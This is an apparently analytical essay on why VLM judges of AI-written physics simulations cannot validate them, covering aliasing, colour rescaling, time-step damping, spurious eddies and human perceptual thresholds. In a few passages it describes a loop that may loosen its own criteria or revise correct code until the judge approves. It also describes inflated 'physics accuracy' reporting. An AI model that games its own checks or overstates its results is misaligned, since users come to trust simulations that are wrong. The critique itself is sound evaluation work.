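The viewgraph norm had an advantage over a critique loop because the experimental results were on the screen. Aida's image scores also require an experimental image for comparison. A VLM that receives only rendered frames and a task description has no experimental data. It can compare the frames with the description and with what it has learned to expect of heated rods. Neither is a measurement of the rod, so the VLM cannot validate the simulation, however accurately it reads the frames.

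A VLM's learned expectations arguably come from measurements indirectly, since its training material includes textbooks and film of real objects. This gives the judge's objections some weight. If the frames show heat flowing from the cold block towards the heater, the program contradicts something people have observed many times, and we can reject it without a new experiment.

Approval is much weaker evidence than rejection. Terry and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in fusion research. If a model clearly fails to predict the ratio of the heat carried by electrons to the heat carried by ions, it must be wrong about at least one of them, but it may be wrong about both even when it gets the ratio right.

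General knowledge of physics can't determine how quickly the rod's surface loses heat, because that depends on the finish of the metal and on draughts in the room. A physics professor knows that a bare rod must lose some heat, and might even notice that the insulated rod's colours fade too evenly. But neither the professor nor a VLM can tell from a strip of colour whether the middle of this particular rod should be at 13, 15 or 17 degrees, so someone has to measure it with a thermometer.

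### Expert inspection as an accepted technique

Simulation practitioners accept the opinion of people who know the real system, a technique they call face validation. For example, an experienced pilot might fly a flight simulator through a range of manoeuvres and report whether it responds like the aircraft. Face validation is useful when time is short or the behaviour is hard to measure. If a pilot's opinion counts as evidence, perhaps a VLM's should too.

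The pilot, however, has flown the real aircraft, and so can compare the simulation with observations of the real system, although these come from memory and have no error bars. The pilot also works the controls and can try the manoeuvres most likely to expose a fault, whereas a VLM in a critique loop usually sees frames from a single run. Experiments can measure how often VLMs notice wrong physics, but even a flawless observer of the frames would lack the pilot's experience of the real system.

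Inspection alone is limited evidence even when human experts do it. Oberkampf and Trucano describe Gass's scheme for officially accrediting a model, in which face validation is one of eight scored areas, alongside code verification and comparison with laboratory data. Terry and colleagues consider qualitative comparison suitable for early model development and for demonstrating general trends. A table in Rider's slides ranks validation evidence in four levels. The lowest level, for low-consequence work such as scoping and research, includes "judgment only". The highest requires quantitative accuracy with an assessment of uncertainty, supported by experiments that include a test of the full system.

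By these standards, a visual judge is acceptable for early screening. It can reject a simulation in which a rod flickers between red and blue before anyone spends a day on a grid study. A developer could fairly say that a program that survives this screening has passed a visual check. Reporting a figure like Shende and Camburn's 91 percent "physics accuracy" overstates the result, because readers will take it to mean agreement with a known answer or a measurement.

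To support a claim about accuracy, the judge would need the computed temperatures as numbers, with an estimate of their numerical error. It would also need repeated measurements of the same quantity under the same conditions, their uncertainty, and how much error is acceptable for the intended use. Film of a real experiment could provide the measurements if someone extracted temperatures or positions from it and stated the error. Some of the data would have to be new to the loop, so that no earlier revision had fitted the program to them.

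Once all of that is available, the comparison takes a few lines of arithmetic and doesn't require a VLM. A VLM could still help prepare it, for instance by identifying from the students' lab notes that their rod was brass, or that its far end rested on wood instead of a metal block.

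## How a visual critique loop writes and revises simulation code

Most AI systems that write simulation code revise it in response to text. For example, *MOOSEnger* (2026) describes OpenFOAMGPT, a fluid dynamics system that passes the solver's error messages back to a language model until the simulation runs. Shende and Camburn's loop also repairs code from error messages, then adds a visual check. It writes its animations in Python and uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for nearly every task, including the judging.

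### From a request to a score

Suppose a user asks for an animation of heat spreading along a copper rod. The model first expands the request into a description of what should move and which physical principles apply. Requests can be on any subject, and for those outside physics, such as economics or psychology, the model looks for a physical analogy.

A second call to the model turns the description into technical requirements with numbers. Real phenomena last anywhere from nanoseconds to years, so the model rescales them to suit an animation at 24 frames per second. For instance, oscillations should run at 0.1 to 5 cycles per second, and objects should move at 0.01 to 1 units per second. The same call writes the criteria for judging the animation. Shende and Camburn give "Does the temperature gradient diffuse as expected?" as an example.

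The model then writes the program, and the system runs it. Syntax errors, crashes, runs longer than 30 seconds, and runs that finish without drawing anything trigger a repair. The model gets up to five attempts. None of these tests checks the physics, and a repair can make the physics worse. Complex simulations typically exceeded the time limit at first, and the model then reduced the computation they needed. Shende and Camburn say this preserved accuracy but give no error estimate. The usual ways to reduce computation are to use larger cells and fewer time steps, which increase discretisation error.

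Once the program runs, the system captures eight still frames at equal intervals, which leave out most of the motion. It sends the frames and the criteria to Sonnet 4.5, which marks each criterion as pass, fail or uncertain. The marks, weighted by priority, produce the "physics accuracy" score. If the score is below 85 percent, a cheaper model, Haiku 4.5, decides whether the fault lies in the requirements or in the code, and the system sends the criticism back to that step.

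The loop ends when the score reaches 85 percent, when three rounds bring no improvement, or after ten rounds. In the last two cases, the user receives the highest-scoring version, even though it fell short of the 85 percent needed for acceptance. The whole process costs about 20 cents, including two cents for judging the frames.

Shende and Camburn chose pictures because earlier attempts to capture numbers from running simulations kept failing. Some programs stored their fields in arrays of unexpected shape, and others computed the entire history before drawing anything. But the loop writes these programs, so it could also make them save their numbers in a standard format.

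The same step revises the requirements and writes the criteria, which is another weakness. Shende and Camburn don't say whether the criteria stay fixed from round to round. If they can change, a later version may score higher because the criteria became easier to meet.

### Rescaling can change the answer

The copper rod takes ten to fifteen minutes to settle. To fit that into an animation of several seconds, heat has to spread about a hundred times faster. One safe method is to divide the heat capacity $s$ by 100, which makes every temperature occur a hundred times sooner and changes nothing else. A language model might instead multiply the conductivity $k$ by 100, which also speeds up the heat. But the final temperature at the middle of the rod depends on how surface loss compares with conduction, and therefore on the ratio

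$$ \frac{w L^2}{k} $$

where $L$ is the length of the rod. For the bare copper rod this ratio is about 2.5, and the middle settles near 15 degrees above room temperature. Multiplying only $k$ by 100 lowers the ratio to 0.025, and the middle settles at 19.9 degrees. The code still contains a term for surface loss, but the rod now behaves as if it were insulated.

Physicists call a ratio whose units cancel, like this one, a dimensionless number. Rescaling preserves the physics only if it keeps all the dimensionless numbers that matter to the problem. For fluid flowing past a cylinder, the most important one is the Reynolds number:

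$$ Re = \frac{U D}{\nu} $$

$U$ is the speed of the flow, $D$ is the diameter of the cylinder, and $\nu$ is the kinematic viscosity, the fluid's resistance to shearing relative to its density. At low Reynolds numbers, the wake behind the cylinder is steady. Above a sharp threshold, vortices break away from alternate sides of the cylinder, which is called vortex shedding. In *An experimental modal testing method for subcritical flow around a cylinder* (2022), the wake was steady at a Reynolds number of 46.4 but shed vortices at 47.4. In the simulations in *Passive control of the onset of vortex shedding* (2021), shedding began between 47 and 48.

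Water moving at one centimetre per second past a one-centimetre cylinder has a Reynolds number of about 100, so the cylinder should shed vortices. If the rescaled version has a cylinder one unit wide and a flow speed of 0.4 units per second, it needs a viscosity of 0.004 to keep the same Reynolds number. If the model chooses the rounder value of 0.01, the Reynolds number drops to 40, and even a perfect solver will show a steady wake.

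A visual judge could notice that the vortices are missing. It might well miss the opposite mistake, where a flow that should be steady sheds vortices, because pictures of flow past a cylinder usually show them. The criteria do little to prevent this, since the same call that chose the numbers also wrote the criteria.

Wind-tunnel engineers face the same problem when they test small models. According to *Aeronautical Speed Regimes and Test Parameters* (National Academies Press), matching the Reynolds number of full-scale flight with a quarter-scale aircraft requires higher pressure and lower temperature, by a combined factor of four. Shende and Camburn leave the scaling to the language model and describe no check on dimensionless numbers.

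Often the simplest solution is to change the playback speed instead of the physics. The rod program needs about 2,100 time steps to cover fifteen minutes. Drawing every tenth step gives a nine-second film in which the copper keeps its real properties. This doesn't help if the real problem takes longer than the 30-second limit to compute, as many flows at high Reynolds numbers would.

### What the loop achieved

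Shende and Camburn list ten test scenarios and report an outcome for eight of them.

| Scenario | What the animation should show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble nucleation | Bubbles forming during a phase change | Not reported |
| Electromagnetic wave | A wave crossing a grid | Passed |
| Adversarial request | A response to an ill-posed, non-physics request | Not reported |
| Rayleigh–Taylor instability | Heavy fluid sinking through light fluid | Passed |
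| Double-diffusive convection | Slow mixing driven by heat and salt | Passed after several rounds |
| Shallow water waves | Waves spreading over a surface | Passed |
| KdV soliton | A single hump travelling without changing shape | Passed |
| Hard-sphere gas | Many colliding balls | Passed |
| Gray-Scott reaction | Two chemicals forming patterns | Below 85% |
| South-East Asian population | Growth shown on a map | Passed |

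The 91 percent average covers only seven scenarios, which Shende and Camburn don't name. Six of the seven reached the 85 percent threshold.

Shende and Camburn also compared the loop with single-shot generation, in which a model writes the code once without checks, on four scenarios. Two of these, a fluid flow and heat diffusion, are not among the ten in the table. They judged the loop's version correct in all four cases. The single-shot flow stayed static and never shed vortices, the electromagnetic wave broke up into a checkerboard, and the heat program solved only for the steady state. Only the single-shot population map was about as good as the loop's.

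The checkerboard and the missing vortices are serious faults, and both are obvious in the animation. In a checkerboard instability, neighbouring cells swing between high and low values, much like the copper rod with the one-second time step. A visual judge is useful here because neither fault produced an error message, so a system that only repairs crashes would have accepted both programs.

Visible faults also appear to be common. In *PhysCodeBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected drafts of three-dimensional simulations from four AI models for 1,400 instructions. At least one draft ran without error for 64 percent of the instructions, but at least one both ran and showed the requested scene for only 31 percent. So for about half of the instructions with a working program, inspecting the picture was enough to reject every draft that ran.

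### Compared with what?

Shende and Camburn use a 40 percent success rate as their main baseline for single-shot generation. The figure comes from *Physics simulation capabilities of LLMs* (Ali-Dib and Menou, 2023), which tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 47 research-level problems. The problems required specialised software for planetary orbits, the interiors of stars, and fluids, plus a general solver for chaotic systems.

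Ali-Dib and Menou graded the code as if it were a take-home exam and estimated that about 40 percent of the solutions "could plausibly get a passing grade". They did not systematically run the programs, expected most not to produce adequate output, and found none fully satisfactory. The difference between this 40 percent and the loop's 86 percent doesn't measure the loop's benefit, because the 86 percent comes from a much newer model on a different task, with a different grader and definition of success.

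Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, set a task much closer to the loop's. They asked ten language models, all released in 2025, to write Python animations of 334 physical scenarios. A VLM then answered several true-or-false questions about each animation, which passed only if every answer was "true". The best model passed on 21.5 percent of its attempts. That result can't serve as a direct baseline either, because requiring every answer to be "true" is stricter than requiring 85 percent of a weighted score.

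In the same experiment, GPT-5 passed on 20.5 percent of its attempts, but at least one of eight independent attempts passed for 59.9 percent of the scenarios. Generating eight animations and keeping one that the VLM accepted would therefore nearly triple the pass rate without any critique. Shende and Camburn compare up to ten rounds of the loop with a single-shot attempt, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

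The loop also has an interpretation step, written requirements and crash repairs, which the single-shot version lacks. Most scenarios passed within one or two rounds, and an animation that passed in the first round can't have benefited from the judge's criticism. A fair test would run the complete system with and without the visual judge, with the same number of attempts, and have someone else grade the results. Shende and Camburn call the results preliminary and ask for larger controlled studies.

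The grading also needs to be independent of the loop. Sonnet 4.5 interprets the request, writes the criteria and the code, and scores the frames, so one mistake about the physics can affect every step. The loop stops at a high score and otherwise keeps the highest one it found, so the reported average includes any scores that were too high by chance.

Shende and Camburn did not compare any scenario with a reference solution, meaning a trusted answer from a formula or an expert's program, though they note that the KdV soliton has an exact solution. In the equation's usual form, the soliton is a hump whose speed is twice its height, so a hump 0.5 units high should move one unit per second. A few lines of code could check that. For the hard-sphere gas, the program could compare the balls' total momentum before and after each collision.

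### When the judge rejected good physics

Shende and Camburn report two errors by the judge. One was a false rejection, in which the judge failed a correct simulation. They considered the Gray-Scott animation correct, but it scored below the threshold because one criterion required energy to stay constant. The standard Gray-Scott equations describe two concentrations and don't track energy. The system also needs a constant inflow of fresh chemicals and removal of products to sustain its patterns.

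Better vision would not prevent an error caused by a wrong criterion, because the criterion is already wrong before the judge sees any frames. An incomplete list of criteria can also cause a false acceptance. If no criterion for a simulated copper rod mentions heat loss from its surface, a simulation that treats the rod as insulated can pass them all.

A false rejection also sends correct code back for revision. To meet the criterion for Gray-Scott, a model could remove the inflow and outflow of chemicals, which would destroy the patterns.

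The other error involved double-diffusive convection, in which differences in both temperature and salinity make water move. Heat spreads through water about a hundred times faster than salt does, and the resulting patterns can develop slowly. The judge labeled the gradual change "static" and rejected the animation, which passed only after several rounds.

Shende and Camburn count this as an eventual success, but don't describe what changed between the rejected and accepted versions. If the first version was already correct, the revisions may only have added movement to the film. The simulation should predict how fast the mixing happens, so a judge that favors visible movement can lead to revisions that make the code less accurate.

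They report no false acceptances, but finding one would require checking the accepted animations against something other than the judge's score. They examined a low score for Gray-Scott and overruled it. Apart from the four side-by-side comparisons, they describe no similar check of the high scores.

### A judge that reads plots

A visual judge gets more information from a picture that contains numbers. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) adds a visual judge to cmbagent, an AI system for scientific research. The judge examines plots with labelled axes instead of animations. For each new plot, GPT-4o writes a rubric of features that the plot should have, and a VLM checks the plot against the rubric without seeing the code.

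The example task was to plot the power spectrum of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The plot shows how strongly the temperature varies across the sky at different angular scales, given by a number $\ell$ that increases as the patches of sky get smaller. The rubric required a first peak near $\ell = 220$, about 5,600 square microkelvins high. In the first attempt, the peak appeared near $\ell = 900$ and was orders of magnitude too high.

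A separate debugging agent read the code and found that the script multiplied the spectrum by $\ell(\ell+1)/2\pi$, which the software had already done. The extra factor is about 7,700 at $\ell = 220$ and 129,000 at $\ell = 900$, which explains why the curve was too high and distorted towards the right. The corrected plot passed the next check.

The rubric worked because cosmologists have measured this spectrum very precisely and GPT-4o had learned the result, so the judge in effect had a rough reference solution. For a new problem, nobody could write down the position of the peak in advance. Even for this spectrum, if the rubric puts the peak at "about 5,600", the judge has little reason to reject a peak at 5,500.

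Some of cmbagent's design choices would also help a loop that judges animations. GPT-4o is prompted to leave out any feature it is unsure about, an instruction that might have prevented the energy criterion for Gray-Scott. The agents that rewrite the code receive a list of problems and suggested fixes but not the rubric, so they can't write code to satisfy it. They are also told to add visual aids such as a theoretical curve or a panel of residuals (the differences between data and model). For double-diffusive convection, a graph of the salt moved over time would have made the slow change easy to see.

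Gandhi and colleagues tested a different mode, in which the system searches for a better model when data don't fit the expected one. They wrote ten tasks with known answers. In one, the expected model is a simple oscillator but the data come from a damped one, and the system succeeds if it identifies the damping.

| Setup | Tasks solved out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Code generation with no feedback | 2 to 3 |
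| Feedback from text and statistics only | 4 to 5 |
| Feedback from a VLM that sees the plots | 7 to 8 |

The most informative comparison uses the same agents and judging model and changes only whether the judge receives plots or summary statistics. Plots raised the total from five to seven with GPT-4o as the judge and from five to eight with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The text-only versions often missed patterns in the residuals that were clear on a plot.

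This is better evidence for visual feedback than Shende and Camburn's scores, because the right answers were fixed in advance and did not depend on the judge. But the differences are only two or three tasks, and the plots showed the data alongside the model, which an animation of a simulation normally doesn't. The only evidence for the mode that corrects faulty plots, which is closer to a critique loop, is the microwave background example.

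### Self-correction without a visual judge

Xie and colleagues built a self-correcting system that writes programs for Genesis, a physics engine that simulates three-dimensional scenes of solids, cloth and fluids. The system does not view its own output. One agent writes the code. If the program crashes, a second agent tries up to three times to repair it. Once the program runs, a third agent adjusts the physical parameters.

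To measure the results, experts wrote 436 assertions for 200 test instructions, based only on the text of each instruction. For example, the first bounce of a ball dropped on a trampoline should reach 60 to 95 percent of its starting height. A program checks each assertion against the positions and speeds inside the engine, so the score doesn't depend on the rendered video. The experts' own solutions pass 98.6 percent of the assertions.

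The complete system passed 70.6 percent, compared with 23.8 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the commercial models tested. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models.

Training matters as much to the improvement as the specialised correction that Xie and colleagues credit. They trained the agents on 1,000 examples with expert-checked solutions. The same three agents without this training passed 30.4 percent of the assertions, and a single trained agent passed 32.1 percent. Only the three trained agents together did much better. Three rounds of generic self-correction raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by just 3.9 points, from 35.9 to 39.8, on a separate 100-point scale for code that runs and video that looks good.

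They also generated five programs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and kept the one whose video best matched the instruction, according to an automatic measure of image-text similarity. This raised the score to 40.4, but part of that small gain is expected because the same measure supplies up to 25 of the 100 points.

The study also allows a comparison between how the simulations looked and what the engine's numbers showed.

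| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Complete system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's rating of the video, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Human rating of physical accuracy, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Conservation and motion checks passed | 35.3% | 81.4% |
| Expert assertions passed | 23.8% | 70.6% |

The assertion scores count a crashed program as failing every assertion, so the third row, which covers only programs that ran, is the fairer comparison with the video ratings. It tests whether quantities such as momentum and the acceleration of falling objects are within 5 percent of their correct values. The rows use different samples of the test instructions, so they can't be compared case by case.

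The visual ratings rank the two systems correctly, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a particular simulation is right. GPT-4o gave Claude's collision videos an average of 3.5 out of 5, while only 37.5 percent of Claude's collision simulations conserved momentum to within 5 percent. A critique loop that accepted anything above the middle of the scale would pass many simulations that violate conservation of momentum.

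The system's weakness is that its repair agent acts only when a program crashes. Its training examples include a ball with a coefficient of restitution of 1.4, which makes the ball rise higher with each bounce. A program with this mistake runs without an error message, so it never reaches the repair agent. The third agent might correct the value, but it works only from the instruction and the code, without the video or any measurements from the run. Xie and colleagues leave it to future work to send failed physics checks back for repair.

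## What an animation leaves out

A better VLM than GPT-4o might have given lower scores to the collision videos that violated conservation of momentum. But some errors aren't visible in the frames, so even a perfect VLM couldn't detect them from the video alone.

Eight frames of the copper rod show only 400 of its roughly 100,000 computed temperatures, and a typical palette rounds each of those to one of 256 colours. Any set of frames could therefore come from an enormous number of results. Most of these would be random nonsense, but an ordinary programming mistake could produce some of them.

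### Frames that are too far apart

In a ten-second animation, the eight frames that Shende and Camburn's system captures are about 1.25 seconds apart. Suppose the animation shows a weight bobbing on a spring after someone pulls it down and lets go. If it bobs at frequency $f$, its position in frame $n$ is

$$ x_n = \cos(2\pi f \cdot 1.25\,n) $$

At 0.3 cycles per second (0.3 Hz), the weight completes 0.375 of a cycle between frames. At 1.1 Hz it completes 1.375 cycles. The extra whole cycle brings it back to the same place, so both versions give the positions 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Their frames are identical even though the spring in the second version is about 13 times as stiff.

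This effect, called aliasing, also makes wagon wheels in films appear to turn backwards. With frames 1.25 seconds apart, a judge can only distinguish frequencies up to 0.4 Hz, while Shende and Camburn's system targets oscillations between 0.1 and 5 Hz. Twelve different frequencies in that range produce exactly the frames described above. At 0.8 Hz, the weight completes one full cycle between frames and appears still, so a judge might reject a correct simulation as static.

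One more frame, taken a tenth of a second after the start, would distinguish the two springs, because the slow weight would be at 0.98 and the fast one at 0.77. The full animation, at 24 frames per second, distinguishes all frequencies up to 12 Hz.

Widely spaced frames can also miss an event. When two identical balls collide head-on without losing energy, they swap velocities. If the program has no collision code, the balls pass straight through each other, and for small balls the picture a moment later is almost the same as if they had bounced. The judge can notice the mistake only if a frame shows the moment of contact or the balls have different colours.

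### Colours that rescale themselves

The sine arch from the verification tests shows how much the choice of colours can hide. If the rod has length 1 and both ends stay at room temperature, the arch is

$$ u(x,t) = e^{-\kappa\pi^2 t}\,\sin(\pi x) $$

where $\kappa$ is the diffusivity, the conductivity divided by the heat capacity. Now suppose the plotting code adjusts its palette in every frame so that the hottest point is always the deepest red. This amounts to dividing each row of temperatures by its peak, $e^{-\kappa\pi^2 t}$, which leaves

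$$ \frac{u(x,t)}{u_{\max}(t)} = \sin(\pi x) $$

The frames no longer depend on time or diffusivity, so every frame is the same, and the animation is the same for copper, brass or a material that doesn't conduct heat at all. In the earlier test, the peak fell from 100 degrees to 8.48. It would have fallen to 29.1 degrees with half the diffusivity and to 0.72 with twice the diffusivity, but all three animations would show the same unchanging strip.

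Matplotlib, the Python plotting library that Shende and Camburn's system uses, fits the colour range to the data unless the programmer fixes it, so a script that redraws the strip from scratch for each frame rescales the colours every time. A judge might reject the animation because nothing seems to happen, but changing $\kappa$ wouldn't help because the frames don't depend on it.

A fixed range with a labelled colour bar solves most of the problem, but small errors still don't show. If 256 colours cover 100 degrees, each colour spans about 0.4 degrees. The exact peak of 8.48 degrees and the computed peak of 8.39 degrees then get the same colour, so even someone who can read every pixel can't see the discretisation error.

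### Time steps that act like friction

A weight on a frictionless spring should oscillate with the same amplitude forever. Among the simplest methods for computing its motion, one makes the amplitude grow and another makes it shrink.

Let $x$ be the position, $v$ the velocity and $\omega$ the frequency times $2\pi$. It helps to track $y = v/\omega$ instead of the velocity, because $x^2 + y^2$ is then the square of the amplitude and should stay constant. The explicit Euler method computes each step of length $h$ from the old values:

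$$ x_{n+1} = x_n + h\omega\,y_n, \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n - h\omega\,x_n $$

When we square both equations and add them, the mixed terms cancel:

$$ x_{n+1}^2 + y_{n+1}^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,(x_n^2 + y_n^2) $$

So every step multiplies the amplitude by $\sqrt{1 + h^2\omega^2}$. For a 1 Hz spring and steps of one millisecond, that is an increase of only 0.002 percent. But ten seconds takes 10,000 steps, and the small increases compound:

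$$ (1 + h^2\omega^2)^{10{,}000/2} \approx 1.22 $$

The amplitude has grown by 22 percent. The implicit Euler method uses the new values on the right-hand side instead:

$$ x_{n+1} = x_n + h\omega\,y_{n+1}, \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n - h\omega\,x_{n+1} $$

Solving for the old values and squaring gives the same factor on the other side of the equation:

$$ x_n^2 + y_n^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,(x_{n+1}^2 + y_{n+1}^2) $$

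Each step now divides the amplitude by $\sqrt{1 + h^2\omega^2}$. After ten seconds, the amplitude has fallen to $1/1.22$, or 82 percent, of its original value.

The loss is the more deceptive error because real springs also slow down. A careful observer could measure the shrinking swing from the frames, but couldn't tell whether friction or the time step caused it. Running the program again with half the time step would show which. A loss caused by friction would stay at 18 percent, while one caused by the time step would drop to about 9 percent.

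The growth can be just as hard to see. If the request calls for a spring whose friction reduces the swing by about 2 percent per second, the growth from explicit Euler with these time steps cancels that loss almost exactly. The spring in the animation then appears frictionless, even though the code's friction term is correct.

Updating the velocity first and then using the new velocity to update the position fixes both errors. With this change to the explicit method, the swing neither grows nor dies away.

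### A fall without a ruler or a clock

An object dropped from rest falls a distance $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ in time $t$, so anyone who can measure both can work out the strength of gravity:

$$ g = \frac{2d}{t^2} $$

An animation without labels provides neither measurement. Suppose a ball drops from the top of the picture to the bottom in one second of film.

| Height the picture represents | Playback speed | Gravity (m/s²) |
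|---|---|---|
| 4.9 m | Normal | 9.8, as on Earth |
| 0.81 m | Normal | 1.62, as on the Moon |
| 4.9 m | Twice normal | 2.45 |

All three films are identical. Film crews use this when they film a quarter-size model building collapsing and play the footage at half speed, so that it appears to fall like a full-size one.

An observer can still check the pattern of the fall. Under constant gravity and without air resistance, a dropped object covers distances in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 to 7 in successive equal time intervals, whatever the scale. A visual judge could therefore catch a ball that falls at constant speed. A wrong value of $g$ doesn't change this ratio, and Shende and Camburn's system makes such an error hard to notice because it rescales motion to arbitrary "units per second".

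A scale bar and a clock in the animation would help, but the program that computes the fall also draws them, so it can label them wrongly.

### Eddies that come from the grid

A fluid simulation with too few cells can produce convincing features that don't belong in the flow. *Performance of under-resolved two-dimensional incompressible flow simulations* (Brown and Minion, 1995) compared two kinds of method on the same problem. Both worked well when the cells were small enough for the finest details of the flow. When the cells were too large, the standard centred method covered its solution in cell-to-cell oscillations, which anyone can recognise as an error. The other kind, a Godunov method, sometimes gave smooth flow that looked physical but contained vortices absent from the true solution. These vortices disappeared on finer grids.

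Two years later, *Performance of under-resolved two-dimensional incompressible flow simulations, II* (Minion and Brown, 1997) tested several other types of method, including centred ones. All of them produced false vortices when the cells were large enough. The discretisation error apparently disturbs an unstable flow slightly, and the disturbance then grows into a full-sized vortex as the equations are solved. The false vortex behaves like a real one because the program computes its later motion in the normal way.

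The usual test problem has two thin layers where fluid slides past fluid moving the other way. A slight ripple makes the layers roll up into two eddies, and some coarse-grid computations also produce a third. Drikakis, Margolin and Smolarkiewicz ran hundreds of variations in *On "Spurious" Eddies*. Of the 13 representative cases they tabulate, four had the third eddy on a coarse grid and one still had it on a finer grid. Small changes to a method could add or remove the third eddy, and no simple rule predicted whether it would appear.

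They also found that a simulation can be inaccurate even when its picture lacks the extra eddy. One family of methods showed only two eddies on the coarse grid. A related family tended to produce three, but its rate of energy loss was closer to that of highly detailed computations. A judge who counted eddies would have preferred the first family, even though its energy loss was less accurate.

Drikakis and colleagues also suggest that three eddies may be closer to what a real fluid would show, although two is the correct answer to the stated problem. The two-eddy solution requires a perfectly regular starting ripple, and when they started from random noise instead, every method produced the extra eddy. A VLM that has learned what such flows usually look like could therefore reject a program that solves its equations correctly, or accept one that doesn't.

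Errors of this kind occur in more than one test problem. *On Spurious Behavior of CFD Simulations* (Yee, Torczynski and colleagues, 1999) examines false behaviour in four quite different cases, including flow over a backward-facing step and a fluid interacting with a solid structure. Kirby and Karniadakis warn in *Under-Resolution and Diagnostics in Spectral Simulations of Complex-Geometry Flows* that a very precise class of methods can exaggerate the size and frequency of fluctuations on coarse grids, because these methods have little numerical friction to damp them. The flow then looks livelier than it should, and a judge that penalises static pictures may even score it higher.

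If a loop has to depend on a visual judge, the centred method in Brown and Minion's first comparison has an advantage because its failure was visible. But Minion and Brown's later result means that centred methods don't always fail visibly.

### Motion that only has to look right

Computer graphics developers accept many of these errors on purpose. A game needs rubble that tumbles believably at sixty frames per second, but players have no reason to care whether each brick lands where a real one would. In *Fool Me Twice*, Yeh, Reinman and colleagues (2009) credit Barzel, Hughes and Wood with introducing plausible simulation in 1996. Animators could then trade physical accuracy for speed or for control over the outcome.

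*Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations* (O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues) describes a system by Chenney and Forsyth that uses this freedom to control an animation. In one example, an animator wants a bouncing ball to end up in a certain place. The system tilts the ground at each bounce, choosing the tilts at random but strongly favouring small ones, and looks for a series of bounces that ends there. Each bounce looks natural, although the ball's true path would have been different.

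To test how much error a game could tolerate, Yeh and colleagues built a scene in which cannonballs and two speeding cars smash into brick walls around ten human figures. They then altered the physics engine to add a small random error to every addition, subtraction and multiplication. With errors of up to 0.1 percent per operation, the scene still looked believable. The largest change in any object's speed was about fifteenfold, though changes that large can come from objects that were barely moving.

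In a simpler scene, two runs of the engine began from the same starting point and differed only in the order in which the engine solved its equations. The objects ended up in visibly different positions, but both runs looked right, so an observer couldn't tell which was more accurate.

### How much wrong motion people accept

Graphics programmers have measured how wrong a motion has to be before people notice, because they want to know how much error they can allow. O'Sullivan and colleagues showed volunteers a moving ball that struck a stationary one, and distorted what happened next. They told the volunteers to imagine the balls in outer space, with equal masses and no friction. After each clip, the volunteer said whether the collision looked natural. The program increased the distortion until the volunteer objected, then reduced it until the objections stopped, and repeated this to find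 the level that the volunteer accepted half the time.

Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*, used a similar procedure for a virtual man throwing a tennis ball. They changed the ball's release speed without changing his arm movement. In another experiment, they replaced the man with a ramp that released the ball in the same way. The table gives the limits from both studies, using Yeh and colleagues' figures for the speed and direction of the colliding balls.

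| What the researchers changed | Accepted about half the time |
|---|---|
| Speed of both balls after a collision | 40% too slow to 50% too fast |
| Direction after a collision | 50° one way to 60° the other |
| Pause before the struck ball moves | 60 milliseconds |
| Speed of an overarm throw | 26% too slow to 48% too fast |
| Speed of an underarm throw | 14% too slow to 48% too fast |
| Speed off a ramp, matching the overarm throw | 35% too slow to 25% too fast |
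| Speed off a ramp, matching the underarm throw | 39% too slow to 14% too fast |

These errors are physically large. If both balls leave a collision 50 percent too fast, their kinetic energy is 2.25 times what it should be. An underarm throw that is 48 percent too fast lands more than twice as far away as it should. Vicovaro and colleagues had even let their volunteers hold a real tennis ball and warned them that the speed might be wrong.

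No single threshold works for every scene. Viewers were more tolerant of extra speed when a person threw the ball, and more tolerant of missing speed when it rolled off a ramp. Reitsma and Pollard added errors to recordings of human jumps and found that people noticed added acceleration more easily than added deceleration, and errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed (*Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, 2003). Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard found that viewers were more sensitive to some types of error when the moving figure looked more human (*Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, 2008). Yeh and colleagues add that thresholds from a two-ball collision are far too strict for a crowded scene, where people overlook much more.

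People sometimes prefer physically incorrect motion. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that people expect a projectile to keep accelerating long after it has left the thrower's hand or a cannon, although nothing is pushing it. O'Sullivan and colleagues report from earlier experiments that a random spin can hide a faulty collision and occasionally looks more believable than the correct result. A VLM trained on human ratings of realism could learn the same preferences, and its critiques would then push the simulation code away from correct physics.

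A game developer can accept errors below these thresholds because nobody will notice them. In a scientific simulation, an error that viewers miss can still make the result unusable. An engineer who wants to know how hard two parts will strike each other, for example, can't use a speed that might be 50 percent too high.

### Errors added by the drawing

The picture can be wrong even when the solver is right. Kirby and Silva (2008), in *The Need for Verifiable Visualization*, argue that the drawing software needs the same testing as the solver, because scientists use its images to judge the solver. They searched five years of papers from a leading visualisation conference and found that fewer than half contained any form of the words "verify" or "validate". Only a handful of the papers they read closely discussed either idea. They also mention a case in which a misleading medical image led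 to unnecessary surgery.

Kirby and Silva's main example is virtual dye, which scientists add to a computed flow to make it visible. The solver stores velocities only at grid points, so the drawing program has to estimate the velocities between them. The usual estimate smears the dye and can create or destroy some of it. In one flow they show, the fluid splits in two without expanding anywhere, but the dye appears to spread out. A judge who compared that picture with the criterion "the fluid does not expand" would reject a correct flow field, and the critique loop would start revising a correct solver.

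The drawing can also leave things out. In *Ray-based Data Level Comparisons of Direct Volume Rendering Algorithms*, Kim and Pang (1997) studied programs that turn three-dimensional data, such as medical scans, into pictures by sampling the data along lines of sight. Different programs produced different pictures of the same data. A program can miss a tumour if its samples are too far apart or if it stops sampling before it reaches the tumour. Kim and Pang point out that the finished pictures can show where two programs differ but not why, so they recorded how many samples each program took along each line and how far into the data it got.

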